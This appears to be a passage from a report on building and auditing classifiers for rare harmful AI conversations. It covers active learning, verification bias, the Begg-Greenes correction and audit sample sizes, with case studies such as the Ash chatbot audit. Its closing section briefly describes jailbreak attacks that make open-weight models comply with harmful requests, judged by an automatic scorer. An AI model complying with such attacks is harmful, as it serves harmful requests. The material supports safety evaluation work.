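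That classifier also had much lower recall on hate against Muslims, at 10% compared with 49% for random sampling. Least-confidence sampling did just as badly when the starting set covered all the religions, with an F1 of 0.05, so a narrow starting set can't be the whole problem.

The harmless examples may partly explain this. Uncertainty sampling fills the training set with comments that are hard to classify. If most of them are harmless, the classifier may learn to treat anything borderline as harmless. The cut-off may also contribute. Silcock and Löwe report precision, recall and F1 at a single cut-off, and a lower one would have increased recall but also raised the number of false alarms.

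DAL trains a second model to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones, rather than relying on the scores. It then selects the texts that this model is most confident are unlabelled. It picks five at a time and retrains the second model after each group, so that it doesn't choose a hundred similar texts at once. On the hate-speech task, DAL found 101 hateful comments, of which 94 were about other religions.

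It is less clear why DAL did so well. Like DAL, Core-Set ignores the scores and looks for texts unlike the labelled ones, but it found few hateful comments and recognized other religions no better than random sampling did. Silcock and Löwe say their experiments do not explain the difference. The two strategies also used different internal representations of each text, so the selection rule may not be the only cause.

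Even the best of these classifiers would be hard to use, because precision on hate speech was below 0.2 for every strategy. For DAL, an F1 of 0.16 and an overall recall of 54% imply a precision of roughly 0.09, so about nine in ten flagged comments were false alarms. If only 0.1% of transcripts were harmful, a classifier with the same recall and false-alarm rate would be right about fewer than one in a hundred of the transcripts it flagged.

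### Why the news task was easier

On the news articles, a narrow start did almost no damage. With each of the eight active strategies, the classifier recognized between 86% and 91% of sports articles, and least-confidence sampling had the highest F1. Every strategy selected world news and sport roughly in proportion to how often they occurred.

Silcock and Löwe suggest that the classifier already separated the target class well, so labelling a few sports articles was enough to teach it the new topic. On hate speech, average precision stayed at 0.12 or below in every round, so the classifier's scores were never a good guide to what to label. The missing part of the news class was also a single topic making up about half of the class, whereas the missing hate speech was only 240 training comments about seven different groups.

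DAL ignores the scores, which put it at a disadvantage on the news task. It found only 83 target articles, compared with 219 for least-confidence sampling, and its F1 was lower. Version 2 of class-balanced DAL found 335 by using the classifier's predictions to balance the pool. This worked because 50% to 60% of the articles the classifier assigned to the target class belonged there. On hate speech, the figure was about 10%, and the same method found only 55 hateful comments.

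Results for a harm with a distinctive vocabulary may be closer to those for sports news, while results for a loosely defined harm, such as encouraging delusions, are probably closer to those for hate speech. These inferences are tentative because they rest on two datasets and one small model, and the hate-speech test set contained only 63 comments about the missing religions. Silcock and Löwe also tuned the number of training passes using random sampling alone, which may have helped random sampling slightly.

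The experiment also did not account for the labeling needed to find the first 50 examples. In the million-transcript example, finding 50 harmful transcripts would require labeling about 880 flagged transcripts. A team that could label only 2,000 transcripts would use almost half of its labels before active learning began.

### Experiments with more common abuse

Uncertainty sampling did much better in earlier experiments, where the target class was less rare. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, used abusive tweets and Wikipedia comments containing personal attacks. From each source, they built pools of 20,000 texts in which 50%, 10% or 5% were abusive. They also used DistilRoBERTa, starting with 20 texts chosen by keyword and adding 50 labels at a time.

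With uncertainty sampling, the classifier needed between 170 and 300 labels to reach 90% of its score when trained on all 20,000. On the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse, it scored 0.855 with at most 2,000 labels, compared with 0.807 when trained on the whole pool. These scores average the F1 for abusive texts with the F1 for harmless ones, so they are not comparable with Silcock and Löwe's. If the F1 for harmless texts was about 0.98, which is typical when they make up 95% of the total, the F1 for abusive texts was about 0.73 with at most 2,000 labels and 0.63 with the whole pool.

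On the Wikipedia pools with 5% and 10% abuse, uncertainty sampling needed only 100 to 150 fewer labels than random sampling to reach the 90% mark. At 5% prevalence, a random sample of 300 texts already contains about 15 abusive ones, and a pretrained model can learn quite a lot from those.

When Kirk and colleagues chose the first 20 texts at random, every run failed on the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse, and a third of runs failed at 10%. At 5%, a random set of 20 texts contains one abusive example on average and often none, so the classifier has little or no abuse to learn from.

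Their keyword rule, an example of a real flag for abuse, counted a Wikipedia comment as abusive if more than 5% of its words were on a list of 652 keywords. It caught 28% of personal attacks and wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless comments. A looser version with a 1% threshold caught 47% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. If 0.1% of comments were harmful, about 5% of those flagged by the stricter version would be harmful, compared with less than 2% for the looser one. Labeling comments flagged by the stricter version would therefore yield about three times as many harmful examples per label, but that version would miss almost three quarters of the harmful comments.

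According to Silcock and Löwe, Ein-Dor and colleagues came closest to studying this problem in 2020. They found that active learning improved BERT's recall the most when a keyword search had chosen the initial examples. But they measured recall for the target class as a whole, so their results don't show whether active learning found the kinds of text that the keywords missed or just more of the kinds they caught.

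### Help from larger models

A large general-purpose model can already detect some hate speech and self-harm content, so it might make up for a poor first classifier. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a large model with a small classifier for data with classes of unequal size. Both models estimate the probability of each label for every unlabelled item, and the method multiplies their estimates. If the combined prediction is confident, the item is added to the training set with the large model's label, without human labelling. Of the remaining items, people label those on which the small classifier is least certain.

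On images, this could halve the number of labels needed. In one test with 100 classes, the method labelled the pool with 67.9% balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, after people had labelled 10% of the images. The best ordinary active-learning method reached 65.9% after people had labelled 20%.

On text, the method performed about as well as ordinary active learning. The large model, Llama 3.1 8B, contributed little because its labels were poor. Its balanced accuracy was 53% when classifying sentiment as positive or negative, barely better than guessing. Today's models are far stronger, so these results probably understate what the method could do with text now. However, none of the texts were harmful. If a large model were confidently wrong about a subtle harm, its mistakes would enter the training set without any person seeing them.

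Barbosa, Gondhali and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective LLM-based Approach to Identify Wildlife Trafficking in Online Marketplaces*, used a language model as the labeller to help find adverts for products made from wild animals. In an earlier collection of about a million adverts, only about 5% were relevant. Labelling 800,000 adverts with GPT-4 would have cost over $17,000, so they had a language model label a small sample and trained a cheaper classifier on those labels.

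Their method first groups similar adverts into clusters. It then chooses among the clusters using a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which returns more often to clusters that have produced relevant adverts but continues to try others. Barbosa and colleagues report that classifiers trained on these samples were more accurate than classifiers trained on random or hand-labelled ones. Trying other clusters might also help a safety team whose first examples cover only one kind of harm, though most harmful conversations are probably harder to recognize than adverts for shark teeth.

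### Resampling after labelling

Many projects address the rarity of harmful examples only after labeling, by copying the harmful examples (oversampling), discarding harmless ones (undersampling) or weighting the training loss. None of these methods adds new harmful examples.

For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected responses from seven open-weight models to 6,000 prompts, which produced 41,944 usable prompt-response pairs. A language-model judge labelled every pair by whether the response complied with a malicious intent. It marked 3.7% as harmful, which left about 1,100 harmful pairs for training after they set aside the test and validation data.

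Mishra and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning does not work well with so few harmful pairs, and compared six approaches on five safety classifiers:

- standard training, with no correction;
- a weighted loss;
- oversampling;
- undersampling;
- oversampling combined with weights;
- focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples that the classifier already gets right.

Both oversampling and undersampling brought the harmful share to 20%. Oversampling to that level would mean using each harmful pair about six or seven times per pass, and undersampling would mean discarding about 24,000 of the 28,600 harmless pairs.

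No approach was best for every classifier. Oversampling worked best for two of the five, a weighted loss for one, focal loss for one, and standard training for one. The success of standard training in that one case is some evidence against the claim that plain fine-tuning works poorly. Llama Guard with a weighted loss had the highest AUPRC, 0.885, while the other four classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.71. The paper gives test results only for the approach chosen for each classifier, so the gain from resampling is unknown. Llama Guard's lead could easily come from the model itself rather than the weighted loss.

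Mishra and colleagues could resample because they already had about 1,100 harmful pairs. In the million-transcript example, 2,000 random labels are expected to include only two harmful transcripts. Oversampling these to 20% of the training set would mean using each about 250 times, and the classifier might memorize both. A team that uses a flag to find more harmful examples can still oversample or reweight them afterwards.

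The study also shows that a plausible flag, such as whether the user asked for something malicious, can be of little help. Source datasets had already labelled 53% of the prompts as malicious, but at least 93% of the responses to those prompts were safe. Labelling only the transcripts with malicious prompts would have raised the harmful share from 3.7% to at most 7%, less than a twofold enrichment.

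Because a model judge did the labelling, the accuracy of the labels was more of a constraint than their number. Of the 1,050 pairs that people also labelled, the judge marked 163 as harmful, while the two human annotators marked 161 and 103. The second annotator therefore considered at least 60 of the judge's harmful pairs harmless. A classifier that matched the judge's labels perfectly would disagree with that annotator on the same pairs.

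### How much a larger count improves the classifier

Most selection methods change both the number of positive examples and the quality of the negative ones, so it is hard to separate the two effects. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (Mussmann, Jia and Liang, 2020) came closest to doing so. One of its tasks was to find duplicate questions on Quora. The text was harmless, but only about one pair of questions in 300,000 was a duplicate.

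Mussmann and colleagues simulated labelling 232,100 pairs with several selection methods. For comparison, they also built training sets that no team could collect in practice, because that would require knowing all the duplicates in advance. The table shows AUPRC, which they call average precision, on realistic test data.

| Training set | Duplicates | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 1 | 0.028 |
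| Pairs a pretrained model considered most similar | 16,422 | 0.251 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 87,594 | 0.325 |
| Random duplicates and random non-duplicates, in the same numbers as uncertainty sampling | 87,594 | 0.190 |
| Highest-scoring pairs in each round | 103,181 | 0.324 |
| All duplicates and an equal number of random non-duplicates | 124,625 | 0.222 |
| All duplicates and the original dataset's non-duplicates | 124,625 | 0.154 |

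With one duplicate, the classifier was almost useless. Beyond that, the number of duplicates didn't reliably predict how well the classifier performed. Two sets with the same number of duplicates and the same number of non-duplicates had AUPRCs of 0.325 and 0.190. The set with 16,422 duplicates did better than both sets that contained every duplicate. Since random duplicates are unlikely to be worse examples than the ones uncertainty sampling finds, most of the difference probably comes from the non-duplicates.

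The original dataset shows how much poorly chosen negatives can harm a classifier. Its creators paired questions on similar topics, so few pairs were obviously unrelated. A model trained on it confidently matched "How do I overcome seasonal affective disorder?" with "How do I solve puberty problem?" The best standard model had an F1 of 80% on test pairs chosen in the same way. But when Mussmann and colleagues tested such models on all possible pairs, with a cut-off that caught 20% of the duplicates, precision was at most 3.5%.

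A safety team that labels only flagged transcripts risks a similar gap. All of its harmless examples would be false alarms, so its classifier would be trained without the ordinary conversations it has to classify in use. The 1,000 unflagged transcripts in the even split help to prevent this, even though almost none of them are harmful.

The advantage of uncertainty sampling also depended on the model. When Mussmann and colleagues trained a different kind of classifier on the pairs that uncertainty sampling had selected, its AUPRC was 0.089, compared with 0.164 when they trained it on the same number of random pairs. Labelled transcripts often stay in use after the classifier that helped to choose them is replaced, so it may not be worth tailoring the selection to one model.

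Enrichment therefore helps a classifier most when there would otherwise be almost no harmful examples to train on, as with hateful threats and self-harm in OpenAI's random samples.

Beyond the first few dozen harmful examples, finding more is much less certain to improve the classifier. Least-confidence sampling found about seven times as many hateful comments as random sampling would, but its classifier had half the F1. On news articles, the same strategy found about twenty times as many target texts and raised the F1 from 0.41 to 0.73. A team can't easily predict which result it will get, but it can find out by spending a small part of its budget on a random sample. It can then train the same classifier separately on equal numbers of random and enriched labels, and compare the two versions on test transcripts that represent the traffic.

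## Measuring a classifier's misses from an enriched sample

A team that has paid for 2,000 enriched labels will usually want to use some of them to test its classifier. In the million-transcript example, the labels provide almost no evidence about the 400 harmful transcripts that the flag misses. Without that evidence, the team can't work out the sensitivity of the flag or of a classifier trained with its help.

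### Verification bias

Medical researchers face the same problem with screening tests. A man usually has a prostate biopsy only if his blood test result is above some threshold, so doctors know little about cancer in men with low readings. If researchers calculate the blood test's sensitivity from biopsied men alone, they leave out most of the cancers it missed. Statisticians call this error "verification bias".

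*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. Imaging is abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 are found to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal images, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 are found to have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, imaging seems to have 91% sensitivity and 58% specificity. Correcting for the different biopsy rates changes these to 57% and 91%, so imaging is good at clearing healthy patients and poor at finding cancer, the opposite of how it appears among the biopsied patients.

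If a safety team labels only flagged transcripts, every harmful transcript it knows about is one the flag caught, so the flag's measured sensitivity is 100% no matter how many harmful transcripts it misses. Labelling some unflagged transcripts doesn't help much if the team ignores the sampling rates. In the even split, the flag would appear to have about 99% sensitivity and 51% specificity, when the true figures are 60% and 99%.

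### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It scales the harm rate among the labelled transcripts in each stratum up to the size of the stratum. If N₁ transcripts are flagged and N₀ are not, and p̂₁ and p̂₀ are the harm rates among the labelled ones, then

Sensitivity = N₁p̂₁ / (N₁p̂₁ + N₀p̂₀)

This method applies inverse-probability weighting to sensitivity. It assumes that a transcript's chance of being labelled depends only on whether the flag fired, which is true if the team chooses transcripts at random within each stratum.

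Suppose raters find 57 harmful transcripts among the 1,000 flagged ones, which scales up to 604. The corrected sensitivity then depends on how many they find among the 1,000 unflagged ones.

| Harmful unflagged transcripts found | Chance | Estimated misses | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 989 | 38% |
| 2 | 5% | 1,979 | 23% |

None of these estimates is close to the true sensitivity of 60%. In two samples out of three the flag looks perfect, and a single additional harmful transcript makes it look worse than it is. The estimated number of misses is correct on average, but the estimated sensitivity is biased because it is a ratio. Over many samples it would average about 78%.

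Cronin and Vickers found similar jumps in their imaging example. Two of the 40 biopsied patients with normal images had cancer, which gave a corrected sensitivity of 77%. With one cancer instead of two, it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%. They also re-examined a published study of a cervical cancer test that had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, and found that one missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

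Bootstrapping can't fix this. If the original data contain no missed cases, neither will any resampled dataset, and the method will show no uncertainty about sensitivity.

### How many unflagged labels it takes

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from inside a flagged set cannot put any useful upper limit on the harm outside it. They also prove that ruling out m or more misses among N₀ unflagged items takes a number of unflagged labels roughly proportional to N₀/m, even if the team labels every flagged item and chooses which unflagged items to label adaptively.

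A 95% chance of finding at least one miss requires about 3N₀/m unflagged labels, or about 7,400 in the example, where there are 400 misses. That is enough to detect that the flag misses some harmful transcripts, but not to measure how many. Each harmful transcript found would represent about 134, and nine in ten samples would contain between one and six of them. The corrected sensitivity would then range from 82% with one found to 43% with six.

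Moving a few of the labels from unflagged to flagged transcripts can help. Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues (1994), in *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests*, used the Begg and Greenes formulas to find the split between test positives and test negatives that minimizes the total number of people who need the definitive test. For a screening test with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and a disease with 1% prevalence, 6.2% of the people given the definitive test should be test positives, compared with 1.7% under equal sampling rates. This split reduces the total by 11%.

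The saving is about 50% when sensitivity is 30% and negligible when sensitivity is above 80%. For the transcript flag, the same calculation assigns 7.6% of the labels to flagged transcripts, slightly less than Neyman allocation does when estimating prevalence. With that split, estimating sensitivity to within ten percentage points would take roughly 64,000 labels, compared with 90,000 at equal sampling rates.

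Obuchowski and Zhou (2002), in *Prospective studies of diagnostic test accuracy when disease prevalence is low*, considered another option, oversampling people with a known risk factor, such as old age, before anyone takes the test. Holtman, Berger and colleagues draw on that work in their review of six designs, *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations*. Oversampling helps most when the high-risk group is large and has a much higher prevalence than other groups, and combining it with a two-phase design can save more than either does alone. A safety team could oversample conversations on a sensitive topic, whether or not the flag fired.

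Holtman and colleagues warn that the low-risk group will still contain very few cases, so researchers may have to assume that the test works equally well there. They note that this assumption often lacks supporting evidence and sometimes conflicts with the available evidence.

Testing a classifier on harmful transcripts the team already has and a separate set of harmless ones takes much less work. This case-control design tends to make a test look more accurate than it is, because the known cases are often the obvious ones. Holtman and colleagues cite evidence that the design inflates the diagnostic odds ratio, a combined measure of sensitivity and specificity, about fivefold on average. Yet for conditions with a prevalence below 0.1%, they list it as the only practical design apart from using routine records on millions of patients. Many of the harms that safety teams look for are at least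 that rare.

### When raters find nothing

If raters find no harm in n randomly chosen transcripts, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed this "rule of three" in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The rule rearranges the earlier formula for how many random transcripts a team needs to find one example, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for n above 30.

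If a sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts contains no harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm among unflagged transcripts is 0.3%, or about 2,970 misses. The flag's sensitivity could then be as low as 17%, so the sample doesn't justify reporting 100% sensitivity without this limit.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule as pessimistic, especially when people combine several of its limits. Suppose raters check the same 1,000 transcripts for ten kinds of harm and find none. The upper limit for each kind is 0.3%, and adding the ten limits gives 3%. But the raters found no harm of any kind, so the limit for all ten together is still 0.3%.

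*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects on Bayesian grounds that upper limits can lead to bad decisions when people use them as estimates in later calculations. It recommends basing the prior on what is already known about the rate and reporting the full range of uncertainty. It also warns that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results. In the transcript example, with zero harmful transcripts out of 1,000, a uniform prior gives an estimate of 987 misses and the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 494.

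Using prior knowledge makes sense if the team has audited a similar flag before. Otherwise the result will depend mostly on how good the team thinks its flag is, which is what the audit was supposed to test. The rule of three is cruder, but it doesn't depend on the team's opinion of the flag.

### AUC from an enriched sample

AUC has the same weakness, though it is less obvious because AUC is a single number that doesn't mention misses. An ordinary AUC from an enriched sample measures how well the classifier ranks the transcripts in that sample. To estimate the AUC for all traffic, Tan and Heagerty weight each pair of transcripts:

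AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ I(sᵢ > sⱼ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ

Here i indexes the labelled harmful transcripts and j the harmless ones, s is the classifier's score, and w is the inverse-probability weight. I(sᵢ > sⱼ) is 1 if the harmful transcript has the higher score and 0 otherwise. Huang (2016), in *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, studied the same kind of estimator for medical tests and showed that the unweighted version can be severely biased. Huang also found that weights based on the share of each stratum actually sampled can give more precise estimates than weights based on the planned probabilities.

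Tan and Heagerty tested the weighted AUC in a simulation with 5% prevalence and their more specific flag. They trained a lasso classifier with a true AUC of 0.88, then estimated that AUC from samples of different sizes. With fewer than about 150 labels, random samples gave unstable results, because a random sample of 100 contained only five cases on average. Enriched samples of that size did give an estimate, but it was noticeably biased.

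With more than 150 labels, both designs were correct on average. An even split was about as precise as random sampling. A three-to-one split was less precise, probably because of extreme weights. Tan and Heagerty therefore favour the even split, which greatly improves training and loses little precision in testing.

That advice may not hold for much rarer harms. In that simulation, an even split of 150 labels would include about 2.4 cases that the flag had missed. In the transcript example, finding that many would take labels on about 6,000 unflagged transcripts. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.95 on harm that the flag catches and 0.70 on harm that it misses, for an overall AUC of 0.85. In the two thirds of even-split samples with no missed harm, the weighted AUC will be around 0.95. With one missed harm, it could range from 0.36 to 0.98, depending on that transcript's score.

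### Precision at the prevalence in real traffic

Precision depends directly on prevalence. If a classifier's sensitivity is Se, its false-alarm rate is F and the prevalence is π, then

Precision = πSe / (πSe + (1 − π)F)

Putting the real prevalence into this formula is not enough if Se and F are measured on the enriched sample, because a flag-enriched sample also contains an unusual mix of harmless transcripts. Suppose a trained classifier catches 90% of the harm that the flag catches and 30% of the harm that it misses. It also wrongly flags 10% of the flag's false alarms and 0.2% of other harmless transcripts. The table shows what a team would calculate, on average, from the even split.

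| Measure | Unweighted | Unweighted, then converted to 0.1% prevalence | Weighted by stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Precision | 35% | 1.8% | 18% |

The weighted column is correct. The unweighted precision is about twice the correct value, because 2.9% of the sample is harmful instead of 0.1%. Adjusting it only for prevalence makes it a tenth of the correct value, because nearly half of the harmless transcripts in the sample are the flag's false positives.

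Even the weighted estimate of precision is imprecise here. Two thirds of the classifier's false alarms are in the unflagged stratum, where the sample would contain about two of them, each representing 989 transcripts. It is easier to measure precision by running the classifier on all the traffic and labeling a random sample of what it flags. In the example, 200 labels would be enough to estimate precision to within about five percentage points. Sensitivity can't be measured in a similar way, because nobody has a list of harmful transcripts to sample from.

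AUPRC combines precision at every cut-off, so it has all these problems. A classifier that ranks transcripts at random would score about 0.029 on the even split and 0.001 on the traffic. No formula converts one AUPRC into the other, because the answer depends on the whole curve. The team therefore has to recalculate precision with weights at each cut-off. At strict cut-offs, a single unflagged false alarm can change the result a lot.

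### Looking for harm that the flag misses

The most dependable remedy is a separate random audit set. If the team samples from all the traffic, it can reuse the labels to test any later classifier, as long as the traffic stays similar. Sampling only unflagged transcripts is slightly more efficient for measuring what this flag misses. At $5 a label, the 7,400 labels needed for a good chance of finding one miss would cost $37,000. An audit of N transcripts will also tend to contain no examples of any particular kind of harm that occurs less often than about once in N transcripts.

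Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that the team has to finalize the flag before anyone looks at the audit labels. If the team uses the misses it finds to improve the flag, it needs a new audit to measure the improvement.

The measure a team reports can also make an audit look reassuring. Lawyers who search large document collections use a measure called elusion, which *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) defines as the share of relevant documents among those that the search left out. The transcript flag's elusion is only 0.04%, even though the flag misses 40% of all harm.

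A cheaper option is to give every transcript some chance of being labelled, for example by always sending raters a randomly chosen one in a thousand of the unflagged transcripts. This adds about 990 labels per million transcripts and keeps weighted estimates of the number of misses correct on average. With so few labels, a single audit will usually find no misses, but a company that repeats the audit for every million transcripts can pool the results over time.

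*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses models' stated confidence to form strata. It also calculates the range of possible accuracies when the labelled items weren't randomly sampled, by allowing every unlabelled item to be either right or wrong. By the same reasoning, if the company labelled all its flagged transcripts and no others, the flag's sensitivity could be anything from 0.06% to 100%.

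Running several different kinds of flags can reveal some of the harmful transcripts that each one misses, without a large audit. If a second flag catches 300 harmful transcripts, and 180 are among the 600 that the first flag caught, the first flag catches 60% of what the second one finds. If the two flags' misses are independent, the total number of harmful transcripts is about 600 × 300 / 180, or 1,000. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones they catch the second time. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related method to document searches, and in its simulations the estimates worked well for deciding when to stop reviewing.

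Flags for harmful text are unlikely to be independent, because explicit wording tends to set off all of them. If the overlap were 240 instead of 180, the estimated total would fall to 750 and the first flag would seem to catch 80% of the harm. Using more flags also costs more, both to run them and to label the transcripts they flag, and the estimate would still miss harm that none of them can detect.

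In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) analysed 403 men who had two kinds of scan and a blood test for prostate cancer. All three results were negative for 221 men, and only one of these had a biopsy, because software had detected something on his scan. The correction for the other 220 therefore depended on one man who was not chosen at random. His biopsy was presumably clear, because the corrected sensitivities were close to the uncorrected ones. If it had found cancer, the Begg and Greenes method would have counted all 220 as having cancer too. Day and colleagues note that studies should verify a random share of people with negative results.

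A team that only needs to choose between two classifiers can skip labeling the transcripts that neither flags. Holtman and colleagues explain that this design gives valid relative sensitivities. If one classifier catches 700 harmful transcripts and the other 600, the first is about 17% more sensitive, but the team can't tell whether they catch 70% and 60% of all harmful transcripts or 35% and 30%.

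The team can also stratify transcripts by score instead of by a yes-or-no flag, and use more of the labels for unflagged transcripts on those that came close to being flagged. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tried this in a simulation of a model that finds paragraphs about wages. The model's true recall was 95%, and taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, with weights, reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

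*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) also uses the model's scores to favour some items within each stratum. For a model that misread 1% of handwritten digits, labelling 100 items chosen this way gave an error-rate estimate about nine times as efficient as one from randomly chosen items. On five other datasets the gains were generally smaller, and sometimes the score-based sampling worked better without the strata. These methods take little extra work once the scores exist, but they work well only if the model tends to have low confidence on the items it gets wrong.

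Suppose 300 of the 400 missed harms are in the 5% of unflagged transcripts with the highest scores. Labelling 1,000 transcripts from that band would find about six of them on average, compared with 0.4 if the 1,000 came from the whole unflagged stratum. The other 100 missed harms would be spread over the remaining 940,000 or so unflagged transcripts, and the team would have to label about 28,000 of those for a 95% chance of finding one.

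## How human review is directed in working AI systems

A company with real users has to decide which conversations people will read, and how much of their reading should go to unflagged conversations. Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, has published an audit in which people read some flagged and some unflagged conversations.

### The Ash audit

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 sessions with the chatbot Ash. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot. Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-injury. The chatbot can refer a user to a crisis line in its replies, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk. The audit looked for sessions in which both safeguards had failed.

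The researchers drew 10,000 random sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. In phase one, a language-model judge read every session four times. It flagged a September session if it found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury in any of the four readings, and a December session if it found them in at least three. In phase two, two psychologists read the flagged sessions that the classifier had missed, and a third settled disagreements.

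| Group of sessions | September | December | Total | Psychologists read | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged, classifier missed | 276 | 68 | 344 | all | 80 |
| Judge flagged, classifier detected | 300 | 156 | 456 | none | unknown |
| Judge did not flag | 9,424 | 9,776 | 19,200 | none | unknown |

In 77 of the 80 confirmed cases, the chatbot had provided crisis resources itself. The other three users, who had all mentioned self-injury, received none in that session. One had used an ambiguous abbreviation just before the session ended. Another had promised to contact somebody, but the chatbot gave no hotline. The third calmed down while talking to the chatbot, which had provided crisis resources a week earlier and did so again three days later.

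Stamatis and colleagues report these three failures as a rate of 0.38% (3 of 800 flagged sessions). Those 800 include 456 sessions that no psychologist read in this review and 264 in which the psychologists found no suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how often a user at risk goes without help. Among the 80 confirmed cases the rate was 3.75%, but the classifier had already missed all 80, so the rate for all users at risk should be lower.

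To cover the two unread groups, clinicians also read 600 sessions drawn at random from the full 20,000, which gave every session a 3% chance of review. They read them without seeing the judge's or the classifier's results, and found six cases. The chatbot had provided crisis resources in all six. The judge, at its December threshold, had flagged all six, along with five false alarms.

Six cases are too few to establish that the judge rarely misses anything. The 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 600 sessions is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.5%, or 100 of the 20,000 sessions.

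Stamatis and colleagues also give a much lower estimate of 3 to 5.5 failures, which they get by dividing the three known failures by the judge's sensitivity. This assumes the judge is as likely to catch failures as other cases. But the chatbot is probably more likely to miss a message that is subtle enough for the judge to miss.

One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not trigger. The chatbot interpreted the code correctly and provided crisis resources, but the chatbot and the judge might also fail to interpret another user's code.

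The random sample also provides a rough check on the classifier. Six cases in 600 sessions suggest about 200 in the full 20,000, and at most about 430. The classifier missed at least 80 of them, so its sensitivity was probably no higher than about 60%, or about 81% if there were 430 cases. Many of the 456 sessions it flagged were probably false alarms, because if all were real cases, the total would be at least 536, well above 430. Reading a random 100 of those sessions would have settled this with fairly little work.

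The audit changed its threshold because the September rule produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with. Of the sessions they read, 16% contained a confirmed case under that rule, compared with 51% under the stricter December rule. None of the three failures came from sessions that the judge had flagged only once or twice, which somewhat supports the change. The paper doesn't report how many of the other confirmed cases the stricter rule would have dropped.

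### Toxic conversations on GitHub

The Ash audit drew its random sample for labelling from all sessions. A team that already reviews its flagged items can instead draw the whole sample from the unflagged ones, as Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) did in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*. A small language model labelled 124,757 conversations on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, as toxic or non-toxic. A second model then predicted which labels were wrong and sent 1,874 conversations (1.5%) to two human annotators.

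The annotators changed 169 labels. In 155 of these, the language model had labeled a toxic conversation non-toxic. After the corrections, 946 conversations, or 0.76% of the total, were labeled toxic.

To estimate how many toxic conversations this process had missed, the annotators read 4,800 randomly chosen conversations that the language model had called non-toxic and the second model had not flagged. Four were toxic, or 0.083%, with a 95% interval of 0.023% to 0.213%. That group contained roughly 122,000 conversations, so the process missed an estimated 102 toxic ones, with an interval of 28 to 260.

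The annotators also read 200 unflagged conversations with a toxic label and found that seven were non-toxic. Scaling up that result removes about 27 of the 946. The process therefore found about 90% of all toxic conversations, with a range of 78% to 97% because the number it missed is uncertain.

Rahman and colleagues report 129 remaining errors, including both false positives and false negatives, and an overall accuracy of 99.90%. The accuracy figure is not very informative, because labeling every conversation non-toxic would have been more than 99% accurate.

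An audit of this size was practical partly because the conversations were short, with a median of 41 words. The annotators spent about 16 hours on the 1,874 flagged ones, or half a minute each. Unlike the clinicians who read Ash's random sample, they could see the language model's label, which may have made them more willing to accept it. If so, the true number of misses is higher. For three of the four toxic conversations they found, the disagreement was over tone, which is easy to read either way.

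The share of errors caught depended heavily on how conversations were flagged. The second model used eight scores that the language model had given each conversation, for qualities such as escalation and subtle criticism. In a test on 898 conversations already labelled by people, it caught 69% of the language model's errors while flagging 9% of conversations. Selecting conversations by the language model's stated confidence caught only 14% of the errors. Selecting those on which two language models disagreed flagged almost 10% of conversations but caught 5% of the errors, which is worse than selecting at random.

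### When a judge chooses everything that people read

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows what happens when people label only the outputs that an automatic judge has flagged. The researchers used five kinds of attack to try to make four open-weight models comply with 100 harmful requests. The judge, StrongREJECT, scored each response from 0 to 1, and people labelled only responses that scored above 0.5.

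The researchers chose this design because most attacks fail. One method makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so labelling the failures would have spent the budget on obvious refusals.

People considered only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT had counted as successful attacks to be harmful. The paper's text mistakenly gives this share as 78%, which is the share they considered harmless. Correcting for this can change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

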